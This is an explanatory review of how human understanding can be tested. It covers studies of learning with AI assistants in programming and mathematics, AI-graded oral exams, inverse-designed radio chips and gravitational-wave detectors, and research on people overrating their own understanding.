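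In *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, Letovsky (2026) looks back at his 1980s thesis on what it means to understand a program. He studied transcripts of programmers thinking aloud as they maintained software. He also built a system that searched programs for familiar patterns, or "motifs", and replaced each one with a reference to a shared library. He hoped the shorter program would be easier to understand.

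Here is a small example in Python:

```
total = 0
count = 0
for r in readings:
    if r is not None:
        total = total + r
        count = count + 1
mean = total / count
```

An experienced programmer recognises a running total, a counter and a filter that skips missing values, and describes the seven lines as "the mean of the readings that aren't missing". A beginner can follow every line without coming up with that description, much as someone can check a proof without understanding its overall plan.

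If the readings are 4, a missing value and 8, the mean is 6. If someone moves the line that adds 1 to the count so that it runs for every reading, the program divides 12 by 3 and gives 4. A patient reader can work this out by tracing the steps, but can't tell from the code alone why the program skips missing readings instead of treating them as zeros. It skips them because a broken sensor hasn't measured zero.

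Letovsky suggests that a program or proof is easier to understand when it is short relative to a library of concepts the reader already knows. He allows that there may be other criteria, and size can't be the only one, since the readable edition of the Riemann proof is about four times as long as the compact one. But his idea explains why the same code can be easy for one programmer and baffling for another.

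### Fifty-two programmers and a new library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested people on Trio, a Python library for asynchronous programming, in which a program switches to another job whenever one has to wait. Three jobs that wait for one, two and three seconds take six seconds if run one after another, but about three seconds if run together. Programmers must write "await" when they call such a job, or the job never runs and Python prints a warning.

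The 52 participants had all used Python at least weekly for more than a year, and more than half had been coding for at least seven years. None had used Trio. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks: writing a timer that printed each passing second while other functions ran, and fetching records while handling missing ones. Everyone had instructions and web search. A randomly chosen half also had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could see their code and write complete solutions. According to Anthropic, where Tamkin works, participants knew that a quiz would follow, but the instructions encouraged them to work as fast as possible.

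The quiz had 14 questions worth 27 points, and participants could not use AI. Some questions were conceptual, such as what happens to a parent task when one of its child tasks fails and nothing handles the error. In code-reading questions, participants worked out when each task in a program would start and finish. In debugging questions, they looked for mistakes. Shen and Tamkin left out code writing because participants would have lost points for syntax errors, which a programmer can fix with a quick search.

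| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average quiz score | 50% | 67% |
| Average time on the tasks | about 23 minutes | about 25 minutes |
| People who didn't finish the second task | 0 of 26 | 4 of 26 |
| Median number of errors met along the way | 1 | 3 |

The quiz scores in the table come from Anthropic. The paper reports a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points, although it also calls this 17%. With 26 people in each group, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 27 percentage points. The group without AI also had a small head start by chance, since six of its members had full marks on an earlier check of asynchronous concepts, compared with three in the group with AI. The two-minute difference in time could easily be due to chance.

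The gap was largest on the debugging questions. People without AI had run into more Trio errors, including the warning about a missing "await", and had fixed them on their own. Their scores therefore partly reflected extra practice that people using the assistant didn't get. I think that is fair for testing who could repair a Trio program, but it makes the quiz a poor measure of what people can learn from reading AI-written code.

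Earlier pilots showed how hard it is to keep people from getting help on a test. In the first, 35% of the people who weren't supposed to use AI used it anyway, and in the second, 25% did despite a stricter warning. Shen and Tamkin then moved to a platform where they could watch screen recordings. In the third pilot, the recordings showed people scrolling between quiz questions because the code in one question gave away the answer to another.

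### Six ways of using the assistant

Shen and Tamkin also used the recordings to sort people in the AI group by how they had worked with the assistant:

| What people did | Number of people | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it debug or check their code repeatedly | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
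| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only conceptual questions | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |

The 12 people in the bottom three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the group without AI. The other 12 averaged about 33%. People who retyped the assistant's code scored about the same as people who pasted it.

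People chose how to use the assistant, so these results don't show that asking for explanations protects learning. Those who already found the ideas difficult may have asked it to fix their code more often. The group that relied on it for debugging was the slowest as well as the lowest-scoring, which is consistent with this. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) has a similar problem. People who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 per minute without it, against 3.86 for people who hadn't asked, but weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask.

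### Practice scores and exam scores

Researchers have to assign help at random to separate its effect from differences between the people who ask for it. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) did this with nearly a thousand high-school students in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. The study took place at a large school in Turkey in autumn 2023, with about fifty classes and four 90-minute mathematics sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some students practised with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, some with a version that gave hints prepared by teachers instead of solutions, and the rest without AI. They then took an exam without AI.

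If we set the average of the students without AI at 100 each time, the results look like this:

| | Practice | Unaided exam |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 100 | 100 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 148 | 83 |
| Chatbot that gave hints | 227 | about 100 |

The exam shows that students learned less with the ordinary chatbot than without AI. The hints in the other chatbot avoided most of that harm, but students who used it did no better in the exam than students without AI, even though their practice scores were more than twice as high. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would think that both chatbots had taught the students a lot.

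People may do badly in these experiments simply because a tool they were using has disappeared. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) addressed this in an experiment on fractions with 667 people by giving the comparison group a sidebar too. Theirs showed solutions they had already seen, so both groups had something on the screen that could be taken away. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, reports that overall, among 1,222 people, those who had used AI did about 0.42 standard deviations worse afterwards. Most of the loss was among people who had asked for solutions and not just hints.

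In the longest follow-up Fan describes, a surprise test after 45 days, people who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than people who had studied without one. Fan also cites data from a learning platform with 3.2 million interactions. After ChatGPT appeared, students there spent less time on the kinds of problem it could solve, and their scores fell on supervised tests but rose on unsupervised ones. These data are observational, but a general decline in ability wouldn't explain why the unsupervised scores rose.

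### When AI raised unaided scores

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found the opposite. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay, and randomly chose who could use AI. On a test without AI immediately afterwards, students who had been allowed to use it scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead. The immediate test had only five questions, so the gain was about a third of a question per student. Students also wrote a new essay a week later without any help, and graders rated the AI group's essays 0.24 standard deviations higher, which is harder to explain by students remembering a few facts.

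These students were learning about a topic and didn't have to repair anything, and an AI system that explains things well is useful for that kind of learning. Most of them also used AI to understand the material. From the chat logs, Contractor and Reyes classed 61% of the AI users as working with the tool and 9% as having it do the work for them. The 9% wrote better first essays than students without AI, but had lost that advantage a week later. Shen and Tamkin saw a similar pattern in their recordings. In both studies, people chose how to use AI, so differences between the people may partly explain the results.

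*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people wrote an email about a business problem, some of them with AI. They then had to give the root cause without AI, as if their boss hadn't read the email and wanted to know it. Contractor and Reyes report that adults with less education kept some of their gains from AI on this follow-up. So a test without AI doesn't necessarily favour people who worked without it.

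### Remembering a line and understanding it

A low score without AI can also mean that people have forgotten details they once understood. Bergh and Vassar (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, gave 55 computing students three small C programming tasks, with either ChatGPT or Google search with its AI features off. The ChatGPT group wrote better code, scoring 89% against the search group's 69%. But on ten questions about the tasks, answered without seeing their code, the ChatGPT group scored 41% and the search group 53%. Two days later the scores were 39% and 52%.

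On one question, asked straight after the tasks, 85% of the students without AI accurately recalled a line of their own code, against 48% of those with ChatGPT. This mostly tests memory. A programmer can understand why a program skips missing readings without remembering whether the variable was called "r" or "reading". The ChatGPT group had also spent less time on the tasks, about 16 minutes on average against 24, so they had less time to memorize anything. The other questions mixed general programming concepts with details of the students' solutions, so we can't tell from the total score how much of the gap was in the concepts.

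Experts lose marks in the same way when they can't look things up. During the warm-up, one of Shen and Tamkin's participants forgot how to add an item to a list, and complained that normally "that'd take five seconds to google". Another, from the group without AI, thought they would have done much better on the quiz if they could have seen the earlier code.

### Examining people on their own code

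A tester can avoid much of this by leaving the program on the screen and asking about it. For the program that averages readings, a reviewer could refuse a change until its author explains why the code treats missing values as it does. The reviewer could also ask what an edit would do before anyone runs it, or plant a bug for the person to repair. Moving the line that updates the count would work well, because the program still gives the right answer for every trial without missing readings. *AI Can Do Your Homework. Now What?* (2026), a report on a workshop for computing teachers, raises the idea of having students modify their own homework during an oral exam. The teachers' main objection to oral exams was the time they take. In one course, 21 staff spent about 180 hours giving 628 students two five-minute exams each.

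In *Explain Your Code*, Sarne, Sagi and Ben Zion (2026) used an AI system to examine 247 students on an operating systems course, who could use AI to write their programs. Each student then had 16 minutes at a locked-down computer, with the program on the screen, to type answers to three questions about particular lines. The AI examiner made later questions harder or easier depending on the answers, and it could ask what the program would do with a different input or after an edit. The models cost at most $1.37 per exam on average.

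An answer that explained both what the code did and why earned 5 points, and one that explained only what it did earned 3. Forgetting a variable name could not bring an answer below 4. One student's program had to respond to signals, which interrupt a running program. The student left the function that receives a signal empty and printed the messages later. Asked why, the student gave sensible practical reasons but got a 3, because the answer left out that the usual printing command isn't safe during an interruption.

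The teachers learned almost nothing from automatic tests of the programs on two exercises, because the median score was 100. On the third exercise, students' exam scores had a correlation of −0.07 with code quality and 0.42 with their average grades across the degree. So the exam measured something that the code didn't show, but it may not have been understanding of that particular program, because students with good grades tend to do well in most exams. To check, teachers could give students ten minutes to read a classmate's program and then ask them the same kind of questions about it. If students did as well as they had on their own programs, the exam would mostly be measuring their knowledge of operating systems.

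Sarne and colleagues didn't compare the AI's grades with those of human examiners. Out of 461 graded exams, five students appealed against their scores, and the staff sided with all five. Appeals wouldn't reveal scores that were too high, because students who get too many marks don't appeal. A separate AI that graded the code made a bigger mistake on the third exercise, where 148 of its 216 reviews took off points for a fault in a file that the staff had supplied.

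Sarne and colleagues cite research from 2021, before ChatGPT, in which about a third of beginners whose programs passed the tests struggled to explain their own code. A tester who attributes every failure in an exam like this to AI will therefore overestimate how often AI is the cause.

*Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI* (Ipeirotis and Rizakos, 2026) describes a spoken version used as the final exam for two New York University classes of 36 and 37 students. Ipeirotis and Rizakos built it after finding that many students who had handed in good project reports couldn't explain a single decision in them. Three AI models graded each transcript, read one another's grades and revised their own. In the first class, all three gave the same mark 29% of the time before this exchange and 74% afterwards. The later figure is weak evidence that the marks were right, since each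 model had seen the others' grades.

Students can also use AI to rehearse for a test. *A Tool-Invariant Framework for Teaching and Assessing Computational Methods* (2026) describes an oral exam in which the teacher removes the comments from a student's code so that the student can't read an AI's explanation aloud. A student could still paste the code into an AI system the night before and practise the answers. The paper argues that anyone who practises until they can answer unpredictable questions has learned what the course was meant to teach. This is persuasive as long as the questions are unpredictable, which they may not be if the examiner and the student's practice partner are similar AI models.

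### Which aids to allow

*AI to Learn 2.0* recommends stating the task, the permitted help and the timing in advance, and choosing aids that leave the person to do the reasoning being tested. By this rule, a test on Trio could allow the library's documentation and the person's own code, but not a chat assistant that can explain both. Allowing a search engine is now harder because many give AI-generated answers, so Bergh and Vassar had to switch those features off.

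If programmers can use the documentation, a quick reader can find the answers during the test, as in the proof tests. A time limit helps, because someone who knows what to look for needs seconds and someone learning the idea from scratch needs much longer, but it also puts slow typists at a disadvantage. A better check, as with the two-squares questions, is to compare their scores with those of similar programmers who have the documentation but have never used the library. The comparison group's scores show how much a programmer can get from the documentation during the test.

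The more basic objection is that programmers will have AI at work, so a test without it measures a skill they no longer need. An employer may not care whether a person and an AI system together can count as understanding something, the question discussed earlier with Barman and colleagues' benchmark. In both programming experiments, the people with AI got more of the work done. Shen and Tamkin reply that somebody still has to notice when AI-written code is wrong. They also expect people to learn even less with agents that do more of the work than a chat assistant does.

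Their reply needs evidence that people who do well without AI also catch more mistakes when they have it, and neither experiment tested this. A tester could give people 20 AI-written changes to review, ten of them faulty, and let them use any AI they like. If the AI finds seven of the faults by itself, a person using it has added something only if they find more than seven without rejecting more good changes than the AI does. The *Tool-Invariant Framework* similarly has examiners ask students whether they overrode the AI. "No" can be the right answer if the AI made no mistakes, so the examiner needs to know where any mistakes are.

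The most useful faults to plant would be ones where the code correctly follows wrong instructions. If the sensor in the earlier example recorded a zero when it broke, instead of leaving the reading blank, the program would include those zeros in the mean. An AI reviewer that knew nothing about the sensor would have no reason to flag them. A person who knows both the sensor and the purpose of the filter can spot the problem, even if they have to look up how to fix it.

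## AI-designed chips and physics experiments

Engineers can build and measure a design without knowing why it works, just as programmers can run code they don't understand. Search programs now produce radio circuits and physics experiments that beat human designs, and sometimes the people who ran the search can't explain the result. A tester can use a simulator to check answers to what-if questions about a design, even if nobody knew the correct answers beforehand, which is an advantage over testing readers of a new proof.

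### Chips that look like QR codes

A radio chip contains metal shapes that carry signals between its transistors and its antenna. One of their main jobs is matching. A part's impedance is the ratio of voltage to current at its terminals, and where two impedances differ, some of the signal bounces back. On a standard 50-ohm line, a part with impedance Z reflects this fraction of the incoming voltage:

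Γ = (Z − 50) / (Z + 50)

If Z is 10 ohms, Γ is −2/3, so (2/3)², or 44%, of the power comes back. A matching network is a metal shape that makes the 10-ohm part act as a 50-ohm load on the line.

Engineers usually start from a standard template and adjust its dimensions, as *Deep-Learning-Based Inverse-Designed Millimeter-Wave Passives and Power Amplifiers* describes. Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton instead uses inverse design, in which the engineer specifies the desired behaviour and a program searches for a shape that produces it. The program divides the design area into small square tiles, each either metal or empty. An 18 by 18 grid allows 2³²⁴ layouts, or about 10⁹⁷.

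Simulating the electromagnetic behaviour of even one layout is slow, so the group trains a neural network to predict the simulator's output. A search program can then score huge numbers of layouts. The search often uses a genetic algorithm, which keeps the best layouts, combines them, makes random changes and repeats. Electronics Online's *Researchers leverage AI for wireless chip design* reports that the method produces complex structures in minutes, where conventional algorithms may take weeks. In a release reprinted by Wireless Design Online (2025), Sengupta said of the shapes, "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better".

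Chip shapes can be hard to understand even when no neural network was involved in designing them. Gruet (2026), in *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before*, describes chips that Vinay Chenna and Hossein Hashemi designed this way at the University of Southern California. Their program starts from a familiar shape such as a spiral, flips a tile at random, runs a full simulation, and keeps the change if the circuit improves. A factory has made the chips, and the power amplifiers among them reached over 30% efficiency at the frequencies that car radar uses. Although both men fully understand this simple procedure, Chenna says he has no explanation for why the shapes work, and neither does Hashemi, who has designed such circuits for almost 30 years.

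### Reading a shape and repairing it

Sengupta's remark may not stay true for long. In *Can Language Models See the Circuit in Pixelated RFIC Passives?*, Zhou and Sengupta (2026) gave the AI model Claude Opus 5.5 tasks that would suit an engineer just as well. The model received each layout as text and had no calculator or simulator. It had to say which pieces of metal were connected, describe the shape as a circuit of ordinary components, and predict its impedance at five frequencies.

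The model traced the connections correctly in all 22 layouts, apart from missing one isolated tile. Zhou and Sengupta scored the impedances by the distance between the predicted and simulated values of Γ. The average error on eight designs from a genetic algorithm was 0.30, whereas the error from an uninformed guess of "50 ohms" every time would have been 0.76. The model was much worse at identifying what the designs were for, and misjudged the intended frequency of all five 40 GHz designs.

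The model did even better on five layouts of randomly placed tiles, with an average error of 0.15. Those layouts weren't designed to do anything. An engineer may therefore be able to predict how a shape behaves from general knowledge of metal and electric fields, without knowing why this design meets its specification. Random layouts are a useful control because studying a design should improve an engineer's predictions for that design more than for random tiles.

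Some of the test layouts gave the signal several routes between two points, which makes good what-if questions. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the electrical lengths of two equally wide routes, meaning how far through its cycle the signal moves along each. The routes cancel each other when

1/sin θ₁ + 1/sin θ₂ = 0

Suppose that at 60 GHz one route is a quarter of a cycle long (90°) and the other three quarters (270°). The two terms are then 1 and −1, so they cancel and almost nothing gets through, which engineers call a notch. Someone who understands the notch can say that making both routes a tenth longer moves it down to about 54.5 GHz. They can also say that making the routes equal removes it, and so does cutting either route, because a single term can't be zero.

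Real routes have bends, which shorten them electrically. In the simulations, notches typically came at frequencies 20% higher than the simple formula gives. Correcting for bends reduced the gap to 3%, and the gap for the model's predictions was 11%. Zhou and Sengupta counted a predicted notch as found if it was within 15% of the simulated one. An engineer who applied the formula perfectly but forgot the bends would typically fail narrowly at that tolerance and pass at 20%. I would ask for the notch frequency and also whether bends raise or lower it, and mark the two answers separately.

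In the last task, the model had to repair seven designs that had missed their specifications. It could change at most twelve tiles and request five simulations. It improved all seven designs and brought five within specification. In one, it identified a large metal plate connected only to ground, and changed two tiles to disconnect the plate from ground and join it to the signal path. It predicted that the share of power getting through would rise from 83% to 91%, and the simulator gave 90%. This is strong evidence that the diagnosis was correct, because the model identified the cause, chose a small change that followed from it, and predicted the size of the effect.

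Overall, the model correctly predicted whether an edit would raise or lower the loss in 21 of 26 cases. Random guessing would do that well only about once in 800 attempts, but the model had chosen the edits to lower the loss, so always answering "lower" might have done nearly as well. A test for engineers should include equal numbers of edits that improve and worsen the design. Zhou and Sengupta also point out that they didn't compare the repairs with those from a simple search that was also allowed five simulations.

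### Detectors that took months to understand

LIGO, the American gravitational-wave observatory, splits laser light between two four-kilometre arms at right angles and compares the light that comes back. A passing wave makes one arm very slightly longer than the other. Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023), in *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, searched for better arrangements of lasers and mirrors. Including a mirror is a yes-or-no choice, which makes it hard to improve a design gradually. They therefore started with a grid full of mirrors and beam splitters whose settings a program can adjust. The program can effectively remove a mirror by setting it to let all the light through. A three-by-three grid has up to 187 numbers to adjust.

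In simulation, more than 50 of the resulting designs beat Voyager, a planned successor to LIGO, even after the researchers tuned Voyager for the same frequencies. The best design for observing the aftermath of neutron-star collisions was 4.1 times as sensitive on average. A detector with 4.1 times the range covers 4.1³, or about 69, times the volume of space and should record about 69 times as many events. These figures leave out thermal noise, which comes from random motion in the mirrors' coatings.

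Rana Adhikari told Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work* that people couldn't comprehend the program's first outputs. Even after the team tidied them up, it took months to work out what one design did. The design sent the light around an extra three-kilometre ring before it reached the detector, apparently using an idea for reducing quantum noise that Russian physicists had described decades earlier but nobody had tried.

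The physicists came to understand the designs partly by changing them and seeing what happened. One design, for detecting supernovae, includes mirrors weighing only 10 grams, light enough for the laser beam to move them. To find out whether this mattered, the physicists ran the simulation with infinitely heavy mirrors. The comparison showed that the pressure of the light amplifies the signal about a thousandfold while adding only a little noise. A tester could ask other physicists what effect replacing the 10-gram mirrors with heavy ones would have.

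Another change tests whether people can tell an important part from one that merely looks strange. Most of the designs the team investigated feed laser light into the arms from the sides, which LIGO doesn't do. When the physicists put Voyager's ordinary arrangement into their all-purpose design, the design's response to a gravitational wave stayed the same. So someone who credits the odd-looking arms with the better response at low frequencies is probably wrong, since the optics between the arms and the detector produce it.

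Simplifying a design is weaker evidence of understanding, because the program did much of it automatically. It removed a part, checked the sensitivity, and kept the simpler version if little had changed. An engineer could do the same without understanding the design. Simplification counts as evidence only if the engineer names the removable parts before running the simulator. "Without loss" also needs a definition, because the physicists accepted half the sensitivity in exchange for a simpler set-up in the neutron-star design.

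### Building the next case

A person who understands a single design may still be unable to make a bigger one. Arlt, Duan and colleagues focus on this ability in *Meta-Designing Quantum Experiments with Language Models* (2024). They trained a language model to take three examples from a family of quantum states and write a short Python program that produces an experiment for every member of the family. Their toy example is a program that draws an N-sided polygon by repeatedly moving forward and turning 360/N degrees. A person who understands this program can draw a seven-sided polygon without it.

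One of their families consists of the GHZ states, in which a group of photons is in a combination of two possibilities, all in mode 0 or all in mode 1:

4 photons: |0000⟩ + |1111⟩

6 photons: |000000⟩ + |111111⟩

One way to build these states is to place four detectors, A, B, C and D, in a ring, with a source of photon pairs between each two neighbours. Each source sends one photon to each of its two detectors. Sources AB and CD produce photons in mode 0, and BC and DA produce photons in mode 1. A run counts only if two pairs appear and every detector receives exactly one photon. If AB and BC both fire, B gets two photons and D gets none, so that run doesn't count. The only combinations that remain are AB with CD, which gives 0000, and BC with DA, which gives 1111. If nothing in the experiment reveals which combination fired, the result is the four-photon state.

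For six photons, you make a ring of six detectors and alternate the modes again. This works for any even number because the source that supplied the first detector determines which source supplied each of the others. A reader who understands this can build the eight-photon case unaided and explain why it will work.

Asking what happens when a source is added between two opposite detectors also catches people who have only noticed the ring's shape. With four detectors, nothing changes, because the other two have no source in common. With six, an extra source joining detectors 1 and 4 spoils the state, because sources 2–3 and 5–6 can supply the other four detectors, which adds an unwanted combination of mixed modes. Someone who removes the extra source from the four-detector ring has simplified it correctly, but may wrongly assume that the source is also harmless in the larger ring.

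Matching three examples is weak evidence that a program has captured the general pattern. Arlt and colleagues tried the model on twenty families. For twelve of them, it wrote a program that matched all three examples, but only six of those programs also produced the correct fourth case. The program for the Dyck 1 states left out terms from the fourth case onwards. A person who continues a pattern by eye can make the same mistake, so the tester should withhold the fourth and fifth cases and ask why the pattern continues as well as what comes next.

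Two of the six successful programs gave rules that nobody had known. One is for a family in which no two neighbouring particles may both be "up". The four-photon version has five terms, the six-photon version eight and the eight-photon version 13. The next has 21, because each valid arrangement begins either with "down", followed by any valid arrangement one place shorter, or with "up, down", followed by any valid arrangement two places shorter. A reader who can work this out understands the target. The harder part, which the program discovered, is placing sources that produce those 21 terms and no others, and a tester who asks only for the number of terms doesn't test it.

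Mario Krenn, the senior author, says in the University of Tübingen's *AI develops easily understandable solutions for unusual experiments in quantum physics* (2026) that it often took his group days or weeks to understand a machine's solution, if they understood it at all. He expects readable programs to help because researchers can apply the rules to new problems. People may also learn different rules for the same family. Gragera Garcés (2026) reports in *Meta-design* that, for one family with a known solution, the model found a rule with a completely different strategy. A marker should therefore compute the state a person's set-up produces instead of comparing the set-up with the model's.

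### Setting these tasks to engineers

The same approach to marking works for most of the tasks an engineer could be set:

| Task | Sample question | How to mark it |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the effect of a change | If you cut this strip from the ground, will more power get through or less? | Simulate the changed layout |
| State the operating limits | Over what range of frequencies will at least 80% of the power get through? | Simulate a wide range of frequencies |
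| Diagnose a failure | This copy works 5 GHz too low. What went wrong? | Compare the answer with the fault the tester planted |
| Adapt the design | Move it from 40 to 44 GHz by changing at most twelve tiles. | Simulate the new layout |
| Simplify the design | Which metal could you remove without any effect? | Remove it and simulate |
| Extend the family | Where do the sources go for ten photons? | Compute the resulting state |

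Nobody in either group seems to have given these tasks to a sample of people and scored the answers. Zhou and Sengupta tested an AI model. The detector team did the predicting, simplifying and diagnosing during their own research, and researchers had worked out the rules for four of the twenty quantum families by hand before the model rediscovered them. These cases show that experts can do such tasks, but not how often they succeed or how much their success depends on having studied the machine's design.

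An engineer with a simulator could answer most of the questions in the table without understanding the design, so the tester has to remove the simulator or limit its use, as Zhou and Sengupta did. A sheet of reference values also affects the score, though allowing one seems fair because engineers use them all the time. The model's average error rose from 0.30 to 0.47 without a table of how simple shapes behave. To test adaptation, the tester should also give a search program the same number of simulations as the engineer. If the program succeeds as often by randomly changing twelve tiles, the engineer's success is little evidence of understanding.

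The detector team also produced something close to a marking scheme for questions about operating limits. They shifted each setting by 1% or 0.1%, readjusted the lasers and other adjustable parts, and recorded how much sensitivity the design had lost. Readjustment could correct most errors, but a few parts had to be made very precisely. A tester could hide these results and ask which parts need that precision. This question is harder than most to answer by pattern-matching, because those parts may not look important in an unfamiliar design.

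### When measuring is enough

Many engineers would say that none of this matters as long as the design works. Measurement can settle whether it does, even when intuition is misleading. Krenn's software once proposed an unfamiliar way to entangle particles that had never met, and Krenn was convinced that it must be wrong. According to Quanta Magazine, a mathematical analysis supported the design, and in December 2024 a team led by Xiao-Song Ma of Nanjing University built it and found that it worked.

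The case for using a design without understanding it is strong for a radio chip. A manufacturer can measure many copies over the frequencies and temperatures that customers will use, and a poor batch costs money but usually hurts nobody. The usual argument that engineers need to understand a design to modify it later has also weakened somewhat. If the specification changes, they can run the search again, which may be less work than understanding the old design. Gruet reports that a design that used to take an expert team six months to a year now takes between a few days and two weeks.

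A measurement covers only the conditions that somebody thought to measure. In the detector search, the program scored each design at 100 frequencies across the target range. When it used fewer, it produced designs with very narrow peaks of sensitivity exactly at the tested frequencies and poor performance in between. Such a design would have passed every check. Nobody intended this, and any search that rewards test results can produce the same kind of flaw. More test points help, but a person who can explain why a detector is sensitive at a given frequency could also have spotted the flaw.

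The original simulation didn't include thermal noise at all, so testing more frequencies would never have shown that it was a problem. When the physicists calculated it for their simplified designs, they found that it was unacceptably high in those with very short cavities between mirrors. The beam makes a small spot on the mirrors of a short cavity, and a small spot picks up more of the coating's random motion. Because they knew the cause, they knew to raise the minimum cavity length from 10 centimetres to 5 metres before running the search again.

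Even a good test must be run many times to rule out a rare failure. A failure that occurs in one condition in 10,000 takes about 30,000 random tests without a failure to rule out, by the calculation that Leyton-Brown and Shoham apply to exam questions. The tested conditions also have to resemble those the device will meet in use, and nobody may know what the rare ones are. An engineer who knows that a notch comes from signals on two routes cancelling can directly test whatever might change the routes' lengths, such as temperature or a piece of metal nearby.

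Explanations can also be wrong in places. For one of Zhou and Sengupta's shapes, standard theory and the model both predict two notches, but the full simulation shows only one. An engineer who trusted the theory would have understood the shape fairly well and still been wrong about the number of notches. Understanding is best used to choose which measurements to make, and those measurements are still necessary.

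How much an engineer needs to understand also depends on what happens after something goes wrong. Zhou and Sengupta say that if a tile-based circuit behaves differently after manufacture, no established method exists for finding out why. Running the search again may not help, because it relies on the same simulator that failed to predict the problem. Small repairs are also risky. *Inverse Design of Electromagnetic Structures via Local Geometry Parameterization* (2026) warns that arbitrary changes to tiles can break connections or fabrication rules, especially in chips with several layers. With three metal layers and two layers of connections between them, each grid position has 13 valid configurations, so even a 10 by 10 grid allows about 10¹¹¹ layouts, too many for an engineer to try them all.

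Physicists can hardly build a gravitational-wave detector first and explain it later. LIGO took more than 20 years from the start of construction to its first detection, and nobody can build 50 rival detectors to see which works best. The designs exist only in simulation, so before anyone pays for one, physicists have to judge whether the simulation leaves out something important. They therefore need to know which effects the design relies on, such as the push of light on a 10-gram mirror, and whether a real mirror would behave that way.

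## Why one test does not fit both experts and beginners

A physicist who works on gravitational-wave detectors and a student who has just learned what they are could get the same mark on a test about an AI-designed detector for quite different reasons. Asking them how well they understand the design would be quicker than testing them but unreliable, because people often misjudge their own understanding, and how badly they misjudge it depends partly on what they have studied.

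### Rating yourself before and after explaining

Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil showed in 2002 that people lower their opinion of their own understanding once they have tried to explain something. *Understanding, fast and shallow*, a later paper on the same effect, describes the steps:

1. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
2. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as a zip or a can opener.
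3. For four of these, they wrote a step-by-step explanation in which each step caused the next.
4. They answered a question that required understanding the mechanism, then read an expert's explanation.
5. They rated their understanding again on the same scale.

After explaining a mechanism, people rated their understanding of it lower than they had before. Rozenblit and Keil called the initial overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth. It was larger for mechanisms than for facts (such as national capitals), film plots or procedures (such as cooking pasta), so general overconfidence can't be the whole cause.

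*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people confuse knowing how to use a thing with knowing how it works. Someone who asks "How does this work?" while pairing a phone with a speaker wants instructions, not an explanation of short-range radio. A programmer who relies on the generalised Riemann hypothesis to test for primes could easily make the same mistake and claim to understand the hypothesis.

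Experts sometimes judge their own understanding better than beginners do, but they can also overrate it. In *The Curse of Expertise* (2016), Fisher and Keil found that people with more education accurately judged how well they could explain topics they were merely familiar with, but overrated how well they could explain topics related to their college major. They were surprised by the gaps when they tried, probably because they had forgotten more of the detail than they realised. Having a degree in a subject is different from working in it, so the finding applies more clearly to an engineer who studied radio circuits 20 years ago than to one who designs them every day.

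*The Feasibility of Folk Science* (Keil, 2010) describes lay explanations as coarse and full of gaps, and notes recent views that scientists' explanations may be similar. A physicist on a large team can sincerely feel that she understands a detector when only her colleagues understand most of it.

### How AI changes the feeling

*Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (Messeri and Crockett, 2024) argues that AI tools will make such illusions more common in science. A scientist whose model predicts something with 97% accuracy may greatly overestimate how well she understands it. The paper also describes two illusions that affect whole fields. Scientists may assume that AI can test every testable hypothesis, or that an AI system has no point of view.

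Their paper argues from earlier experiments rather than reporting a new one. In one experiment, people who were told that scientists understood a phenomenon well rated their own understanding of it higher, though they had learned nothing about how it worked. In others, people overestimated their knowledge after searching the internet for explanations or answering test questions with AI. If the first result carries over to proofs, hearing that Lean has accepted a proof could by itself raise people's ratings of how well they understand it. A tester could check this by telling only half the readers that Lean accepted the proof and comparing the two groups' ratings.

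A lot of research on AI explanations still relies on ratings. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) reports that when an AI system added written explanations to charts of how another system made its decisions, people's average rating of their own understanding rose by 0.35 points and their trust by 0.26. These ratings don't measure whether anyone understood the decisions better.

Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun compared AI summaries with web search in seven experiments, published in October 2025. *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* (Hedrih, 2026) describes several of them. In one, 1,104 people used either Google or ChatGPT to learn how to plant a vegetable garden, then wrote advice for a friend. In another, 1,979 people saw the same information either as a set of linked websites or as a ChatGPT-style summary. People who used AI summaries spent less time learning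 and wrote shorter, more similar advice.

They also reported learning fewer new things, the opposite of what we would expect from an illusion of understanding. Adding links to the summaries didn't remove the difference. Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy — but it’s shallow* reports that only about a quarter of the roughly 800 people in that experiment clicked on one. Melumad and Yun measured depth of knowledge by people's own reports and the advice they wrote, so these results don't show how many gardening questions either group could have answered. Participants' pay didn't depend on the quality of their advice, so some of the short answers may reflect low effort more than shallow knowledge.

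*More polished, not necessarily more learned* describes an experiment in which undergraduates who used ChatGPT reported being more engaged but did worse on a test than students who studied in the usual way. *Designing and Evaluating AI Margin Notes in Document Reader Software* (2025) found that 36 readers generally thought they had performed worse when they did more of the note-taking themselves, but their comprehension scores were no higher or lower.

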